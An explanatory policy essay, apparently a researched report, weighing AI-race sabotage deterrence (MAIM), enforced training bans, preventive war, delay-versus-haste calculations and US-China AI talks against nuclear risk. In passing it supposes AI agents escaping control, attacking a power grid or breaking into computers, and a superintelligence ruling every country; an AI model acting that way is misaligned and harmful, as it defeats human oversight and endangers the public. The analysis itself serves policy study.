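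Rivals can easily avoid doing what that threat is meant to deter, but MAIM requires them to give up a project they may think their future depends on. AI companies are also handing their research over to AI gradually, so there may be no single day when it becomes fully automated.

States may also have little time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let governments set earlier red lines. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* acknowledges that a leap in AI capabilities could catch China unawares, but says such a leap would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far.

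Companies might learn to hide AI projects by spreading training over many sites or putting data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that most AI companies have weak security against foreign spies. But a state can locate a data centre without knowing what runs inside it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict.

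Destroying data centres might not delay a rival for long. Suppose a country's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent worldwide rate, and new chips keep arriving on schedule after an attack. If the country lost half its computing power, it would regain its old level in about five months (ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.44 years). If it lost 90%, it would take about eight months. New buildings and power connections would probably take longer, but an attacker who wanted a delay of several years would have to stop the supply of chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

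According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 American nuclear policy review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and if the United States expected this, it might ignore their threats. Missile strikes would carry an even greater risk of escalation than cyberattacks, especially while most people regard training an AI model as normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once governments understand the stakes, and they argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war.

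The safer options may also disappear as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI systems could find and fix a project's security flaws until even a powerful state could no longer sabotage it. That would leave only missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. But much of the same protection stops criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models, so governments would be reluctant to go without it.

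Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, then writing for RAND, made perhaps the most damaging criticism, that a country threatened with sabotage has nothing to lose by continuing its AI project. Giving in would end the project just as successful sabotage would, so the country might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a country refuses to stop. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it also rejected inspection and negotiation, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for MAIM as a source of delay and information, but a much weaker one for MAIM as a stable arrangement like mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will last only some years, until countries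 can move to something easier to verify.

Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say that many critics are objecting to the race itself, since rivals would spy, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM. That is true, but it does not settle whether openly threatening sabotage would make matters better or worse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

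MAIM's original proponents are not known to have revised it in 2026. The newest alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States make its AI industry hard to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets them first. An attack would then achieve less, and losing the race would be less frightening. The strategy would be expensive up front and would not protect anyone from an AI that escaped human control.

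### Would losing the race be bad enough to justify a war?

MAIM is based on the assumption that a lead in superintelligence could make a country all-powerful. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this depends on whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the country that wins the AI race will not rule the world. Goldstein and Salib expect that a United States without AGI could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A China with AGI could therefore win conflicts there and elsewhere. The world might see many more conventional wars without a much higher risk of all-out nuclear war.

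If AGI does break deterrence, they think everyone is in danger, whoever wins. A desperate government could loosen or automate control over launches. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by blowing up a hidden stockpile on its own soil, though that threat would be hard to believe, since its own people would be among the first to die.

Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know whether AGI would break deterrence. Deterrence seems likely to hold for the next ten years unless one country gains a much larger lead. If it holds, nuclear weapons that survive an attack would make war more damaging and protect a country that loses the race. In the worked example, if that country could expect to keep 0.3 instead of 0.1, even a war that did 0.3 in damage would never be worth fighting.

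Fearon himself reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points to North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can outbid one with a far better army. He argues that if every country's cities remain vulnerable to nuclear weapons after AGI is built, getting it first gives no advantage large enough to justify a preemptive attack.

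Fearon's argument is about conquest and coercion, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. His argument would not reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to escape control and kill everyone.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for RAND and also judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

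In the worked example, suppose a country with the only AGI holds 0.9 and expects to fall back to 0.5 if its rival catches up. If its AI would let it keep 0.9 with war losses of only 0.1, it would expect to do better by fighting whenever the rival had more than a 25% chance of catching up. The numbers are invented, but they show that the leader can have a stronger motive to attack than the country that is behind, provided the leader no longer fears nuclear retaliation.

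China might also have little desire to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but does not guide its AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

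These reasons affect leaders' decisions only as far as leaders understand them. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can do. The newsletter Import AI describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments. Keeping leaders ignorant of powerful AI seems irresponsible, but the RAND research suggests that leaders who believe in it are more likely to attack.

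### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, wants governments to use force for a different purpose: to enforce an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He called for the ban in a 2023 essay for *Time*. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. In 2025 he and Nate Soares argued for a ban at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

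Yudkowsky proposed conventional strikes, so the nuclear risk comes from how the target might respond. Unlike a country that sabotages its rival and continues its own research, the countries enforcing his ban would also have to obey it. If they admitted inspectors, the target would have less reason to suspect them of wanting superintelligence for themselves.

His argument follows from his belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If we count only people now alive and assume that a nuclear war would kill a quarter of them, a ban that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points would save lives on average as long as it raised the risk of nuclear war by less than 40 points. If the ban cut the risk of extinction by only 0.1 points, the limit would be 0.4 points. Estimates of the AI risk differ by at least that much, so people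 who agree about how bad nuclear war would be can still disagree about the ban.

One objection is that this reasoning could excuse almost any war if a government were confident enough, and governments have been confidently wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to remove weapons of mass destruction it believed Iraq had, but investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Judging how close a hidden computer program is to superintelligence would be harder than finding a weapons factory.

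A second problem is that bombing data centres in the United States or China to enforce a ban would risk the nuclear war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A ban would therefore probably work only if both countries supported it. If they did, they could enforce it on most other countries with little nuclear risk. The hardest part would then be keeping both of them in the agreement, and airstrikes would be a poor way to do that.

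The ban could also become harder to enforce over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous system may need fewer chips, and inspectors would have to watch smaller sites. Supporters can reply that nearly all the best chips pass through a few companies, so governments could stop most violations by controlling sales long before they considered bombing. Governments would need to act before those chips spread much further or someone built another supply chain.

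Some supporters of using force to stop the development of superintelligence argue that this is not unusually violent, since every law ultimately relies on force. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to stop unless each could reliably detect and block cheating. They hope that the ability to sabotage one another's projects could make an agreement enforceable.

### What governments have done so far

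No country is known to have attacked another specifically to stop it from building advanced AI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which have had mixed results. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which did not rebuild it. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts believe the United States and Israel created, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

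None of those targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither country attacked. These few cases fit the worked example, although the leaders involved had other reasons not to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that a powerful country may use force to deny a rival a dangerous technology, but it is much weaker evidence that a country would attack a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 also left inspectors unable to account for much of its enriched uranium. An attack with the same effect on AI projects would undermine MAIM, which relies on each side knowing what the other is building.

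In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that this disrupted some American military capabilities. But Iran was attacking commercial computing in a war that had begun for other reasons, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore only weak evidence that anyone would start a war to destroy data centres, though they are good evidence that missiles can damage them.

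TechRadar's headline also overstates what CNAS recommended in August 2026. CNAS recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, along with preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI. The report's author, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, listed sabotage, cyberattacks and bombing among the ways to stop China from getting AGI first. He thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he called bombing the most dangerous option. Still, a former White House official discussed strikes on a nuclear power's data centres as a policy option, which would have seemed extraordinary a few years earlier.

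Official statements show fear of losing the AI race but no declared plan to attack a rival. In September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". An executive order from November 2025 had compared the urgency of its task to that of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). According to *We're all going to die?*, China's minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither is known to have said publicly what kind of AI project it would attack.

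Washington has not clearly said how it would respond to an attack on its own AI projects either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and suggests that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign government steals its models or sabotages its data centres. Mueller warns that a precise commitment can backfire, because a rival may feel safe doing anything just short of what would trigger a response. Secret attacks would be even harder to deter, since a government that expects to escape blame has little reason to fear punishment.

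These fears could do the most harm in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Losing Taiwan's chip plants would hurt the United States more than China in the race, since Chinese companies already manage largely without them. If China's leaders thought they were about to lose the race, they would have another reason to blockade or invade the island, and the United States would have another reason to defend it.

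## Does the danger of nuclear war argue for building advanced AI sooner or later?

The danger of nuclear war is a weak reason to hurry for anyone who thinks a few more years of work would make advanced AI even slightly safer. If the median nuclear expert's estimate of the risk is right, a ten-year delay carries about a 2.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but only about a 0.1% chance of one that permanently prevents an age of abundance. The case for hurrying is stronger for people who doubt that waiting would help, or who want to reach abundance within their own lifetimes.

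### The argument for haste

Supporters of building advanced AI sooner point out that small annual risks add up. At 0.26% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear catastrophe is 23% over a century and 92% over a thousand years. A financial collapse or drought that people could survive on its own can also lead to a war that turns nuclear. Supporters conclude that humanity needs a way to end this danger, and that it faces the risk again each year until it finds one.

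Some people conclude that the danger of nuclear war makes it reckless to slow AI down. In the 1990s and 2000s it was easy to believe that trade, education and democracy would bring lasting peace. Wealth depended more on skills than on land, which made conquest less profitable. Xi Jinping's return to personal rule and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then showed how quickly such progress can reverse. A superintelligent AI might find political solutions that people can't, and it would have no nation of its own to favour.

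A few people also argue from astronomy that most civilisations may destroy themselves with weapons before they build AI. An AI that destroyed its creators would survive them and might spread through the galaxy, where we could notice it, but we see no sign of one. Critics reply that an AI spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive with almost no warning, so the fact that we haven't seen one is poor evidence either way.

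Those who favor building advanced AI later reply that the main argument for building it sooner assumes an AI people can control and trust, which nobody yet knows how to build. They would accept another decade of nuclear danger in exchange for a decade of work on that problem, because humanity would probably survive a nuclear war but might not survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

### How could AI end the danger?

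AI could search satellite images and trade records for hidden weapons, which might make governments more willing to agree to deep cuts in their arsenals. But the United States and Russia inspected each other's weapons for years without AI, and New START expired because relations between them broke down. A system that could count all of a country's mobile missiles would also help an attacker target them.

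AI advisers might also give each side a more accurate idea of how a war would go and suggest compromises. That would help governments that misjudge each other, but it would do less for a government that fears a rival will break its promises after growing stronger, the problem James Fearon described. Each side would also want to know who had trained the advisers.

A defence that stopped nearly every missile would be welcome if all the nuclear powers got it at once. If one country was going to get it first, the others might act before it was ready, because afterwards they could no longer deter that country. Preparing to feed people during a nuclear winter would threaten nobody, but it doesn't require advanced AI.

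The most direct way to end the danger of nuclear war would be for one power to use superintelligence to disarm the rest. Everyone else would then have to trust that power indefinitely. Its rivals might also foresee being disarmed, so the risk of war could be highest just before it happened. An AI that ruled every country would also end the rivalry, but it would mean the loss of human control that many people fear.

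Better verification and bargaining are therefore the most desirable of these options, but they would probably reduce the danger without ending it. If advanced AI removed only half of the nuclear hazard, the added nuclear risk from delaying AI would be half as large as in the calculations below.

### The price of a ten-year delay

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous situation. A step risk, such as the arrival of superintelligence, comes with a single event. Delaying superintelligence prolongs exposure to state risks but may give people time to reduce the step risk.

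Under the middle assumptions of the earlier comparison, 4% of nuclear catastrophes and half of AI catastrophes permanently prevent abundance. A delay then lowers the total chance of permanent loss if

fall in AI risk × 0.5 > nuclear risk during the delay × 0.04

| Ten-year delay | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Annual hazard | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe | 2.5% | 0.5% |
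| Chance of permanent loss from nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Fall in AI risk needed to justify the delay | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |
| Fall needed if 24% of nuclear catastrophes were permanent | 1.2 points | 0.24 points |

At the experts' nuclear hazard, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it removes just one twenty-fifth of a 5% risk of AI catastrophe, or a fifth of a 1% risk. The superforecasters' lower figures give a similar answer. They put the AI risk over ten years at about 0.2%, and the delay would have to remove 0.04 points, or a fifth, of that risk.

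These results depend heavily on the weight given to permanence. Someone who thinks all catastrophes are equally bad would want the delay to lower AI risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is half of a 5% risk and more than all of a 1% risk.

McAleese reaches a more one-sided result, in favor of waiting. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the combined existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than the yearly reduction in AI risk. Even if safety research were a hundred times less effective than he guesses, waiting would still lower the total existential risk.

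He thinks the best argument for building advanced AI sooner is the danger from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If a safe superintelligence came first, it could help people survive these dangers.

Nobody has measured how much safer AI becomes with each year of delay, and a badly designed delay could make AI more dangerous. If governments banned large training runs for ten years but let computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 9,500 times as much computing power when the ban ended. The first new project could then produce a system far more capable than any that researchers had studied. McAleese calls this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. He also expects cheap hardware to let more groups build superintelligence,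 including some that could not afford a safety team.

Most of the delays under discussion are much shorter. At the experts' estimated rate of nuclear war, the one- or two-year slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed would add at most about 0.5 percentage points of nuclear risk. It would need to lower the AI risk by only about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### How much AI risk is worth accepting?

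Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) turns the trade into a rule for when to launch. Let *h* be the annual chance of losing everything without superintelligence, *R* the chance that launching it ends in disaster, and *k* the proportion by which safety work reduces *R* each year. A year's wait lowers the launch risk by *kR* but costs a fraction *h* of the chance of success, which is 1 − *R*. Waiting stops being worthwhile when *kR* = *h*(1 − *R*), so the highest risk worth accepting is

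R = h / (h + k)

The next table assumes that the launch risk starts at 10% and that safety work cuts it by 10% a year. The first two hazards come from the nuclear experts' median, and the third is invented.

| What the decision-maker counts as losing everything | Annual chance | Highest acceptable AI risk | Wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war that permanently prevents abundance | 0.01% | 0.1% | 46 years |
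| Any nuclear catastrophe | 0.26% | 2.5% | 14 years |
| The destruction of its own country | 1% | 9% | 1 year |

A government that fears for its own survival would therefore launch advanced AI decades earlier than someone who cares about humanity's whole future, even if they agreed about how dangerous it was. Binder concludes that a new safety technique could lower the risk enough for a frightened government to launch the AI, while leaving the risk higher than the rest of humanity should accept.

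Slow progress on safety can also be a reason to launch sooner. If the launch risk fell by only 2% a year, the second decision-maker in the table would launch immediately at any risk up to 11.5%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a case for moving sooner that considers only people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. An immediate launch would then raise average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

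Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety work, many of his scenarios favour moving quickly to AI that could be deployed, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study.

Bostrom's reasons for building advanced AI sooner are mainly about curing ageing, and the danger of nuclear war adds little to them. He puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. If a nuclear catastrophe killed a billion people on average, a 2.5% chance of one would add 25 million expected deaths, which is only 4% of the 620 million.

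Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion expected people to cite its calculation in support of speeding up, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective, which he would not endorse all things considered. If future generations count too, extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people now alive, and a long wait before building superintelligence is easier to justify.

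Material abundance is a weaker reason for haste than longer life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster growth against a higher risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Bostrom's main calculations assume that each doubling of lifespan is worth more than the last. A person could reasonably hold both views, and would then accept a much higher risk of extinction for a cure for ageing than for the robots and cheap goods in Musk's forecast.

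### A race could raise the hazard

The calculations so far assume that AI development doesn't affect the risk of nuclear war. But a race for superintelligence could raise that risk by making governments fear losing their ability to retaliate, encouraging sabotage, or making Taiwan more valuable. Bostrom himself warns that AI just short of human level might raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war.

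The table compares a race that produces advanced AI in five years with a slowdown that produces it in fifteen. Each hazard is a multiple of the experts' median.

| Path | Annual hazard | Chance of nuclear catastrophe before advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year race, no effect on the hazard | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| Five-year race that doubles it | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Five-year race that triples it | 0.8% | 3.8% |
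| Fifteen-year slowdown, no effect on the hazard | 0.26% | 3.8% |
| Fifteen-year slowdown that doubles it | 0.5% | 7.4% |

If the race tripled the hazard, the slower path would carry no extra nuclear risk. Experts in the 2024 survey expected an increase that large from a conventional war between Russia and NATO, and nobody has good evidence that an AI race is as dangerous as that.

The last row covers a slowdown that raises the hazard, which could happen if, for example, governments accused one another of cheating or threatened to bomb secret data centres. Compared with a race that had no effect on the hazard, such a slowdown would add about six percentage points of nuclear risk. To be worthwhile, it would need to lower AI risk by about half a percentage point. A reduction of that size is plausible if the AI risk is 10% but hard to justify if it is 1%.

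The danger of nuclear war may not fall as soon as advanced AI arrives, either. Governments would need time to deploy it and agree on what it could do, and the country that had it first might be tempted to use its advantage. Building it sooner could then bring the most dangerous period forward without making it shorter.

### Measures that could lower both dangers

Directly reducing the risk of nuclear war would make it less dangerous to wait for safer AI. It would also reduce the danger from AI, because countries on better terms can more easily agree on limits. McAleese therefore counts keeping the peace among the few measures that are very likely to help, whether nuclear war or AI is the larger danger.

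In the 2024 nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues asked participants about six general policies. They also asked how likely each was to be adopted, and how much that likelihood would change if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote it. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption (with $500 million) | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption (with $500 million) |
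|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% (25%) | 15% | 10% (18%) |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15% (30%) | 10% | 7% (10%) |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 20% (30%) | 7% | 9% (12%) |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 10% (20%) | 3% | 4% (5%) |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% | 5% (7%) |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 5% (6.5%) | 3% | 5% (9%) |
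| All six together | 50% | Not asked | 42% | Not asked |

The crisis network would link the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states over encrypted lines built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks. Supporters pointed to the Cuban missile crisis, when slow communication made a dangerous situation worse. Sceptics replied that some governments already ignore their hotlines, and that a better line would not remove the reasons for war.

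In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways its own weapons or warning systems could cause a war by mistake. Such a review costs little and requires no trust in a rival. It would do less to prevent deliberate attacks, which some participants considered the much larger danger. Some participants thought countries such as North Korea and Israel were unlikely to take part.

Cutting the hazard by 25% over ten years removes about as much nuclear risk as having AI end the danger two and a half years early, without any of the risk from rushing AI. All six policies together would remove as much as having AI end the danger five years early. But even with the extra money, the median expert gave none of the six more than a 30% chance of being adopted.

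The money might still be well spent. According to the experts' medians, $500 million would raise the chance of a crisis network by 10 points, and the network would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.85 points. Since a nuclear catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, this would save at least 8,500 lives on average, for at most about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians imply about $625,000 each. Both are far below the $10 million or more that American regulators commonly consider reasonable to spend to prevent one death. Multiplying medians from different questions is crude, but these costs would have to be too low by a factor of 16 or more to change that conclusion.

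There seems to be no reliable comparison of spending to reduce the two dangers. Governments spend tens of billions of dollars a year on nuclear forces that they say prevent war, and AI companies mix safety research with work that improves their products, so a total for either would depend mostly on what it included. Philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction clearly fell when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, which makes it more likely that a modest sum could do some good there, even if AI is the larger threat.

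### The US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met for high-level talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024, after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden discussed the idea in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

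The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term by 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the two sides planned another exchange by November.

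VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to disclose and find technical staff to handle the messages. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one reason to use the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

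Such a channel could reduce both dangers. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might mistake it for the start of a war, and a prompt warning could prevent that. But China might not believe the warning, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also blame a runaway AI. Technical staff who already knew one another would therefore be more useful than a telephone number. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Their institute also designed CATALINK, a proposed network of the kind the survey's participants favoured.

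The results so far are thin. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to unspecified "joint guardrails", and China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. By early December, neither government was known to have said that the channel was working.

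### Measures that trade one danger for the other

American export controls slow China's progress by limiting its access to advanced chips. A longer lead could give American companies time to be careful, if they chose to use it that way. But the controls also give China less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip plants, and they have already disrupted one attempt to talk about AI safety.

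Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China threatened countermeasures, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports, but both leaders kept the dispute from spoiling the summit. The day after the meeting, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to NPR. Such a ban would keep chips out of China's reach, but it would concentrate more of the world's AI computing power in the United States, which a large nuclear war would probably devastate.

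Missile defence poses a similar problem. A few dozen interceptors could save a city from an accidental launch or a small attack and do little harm, but a system designed to stop every missile would add to fears of a disarming strike.

A race for a decisive lead in AI offers the largest reward but also carries the largest risk of both AI catastrophe and nuclear war. The winner might be able to end nuclear rivalry for good, but it would have to spend less time on safety and risk a preventive attack.
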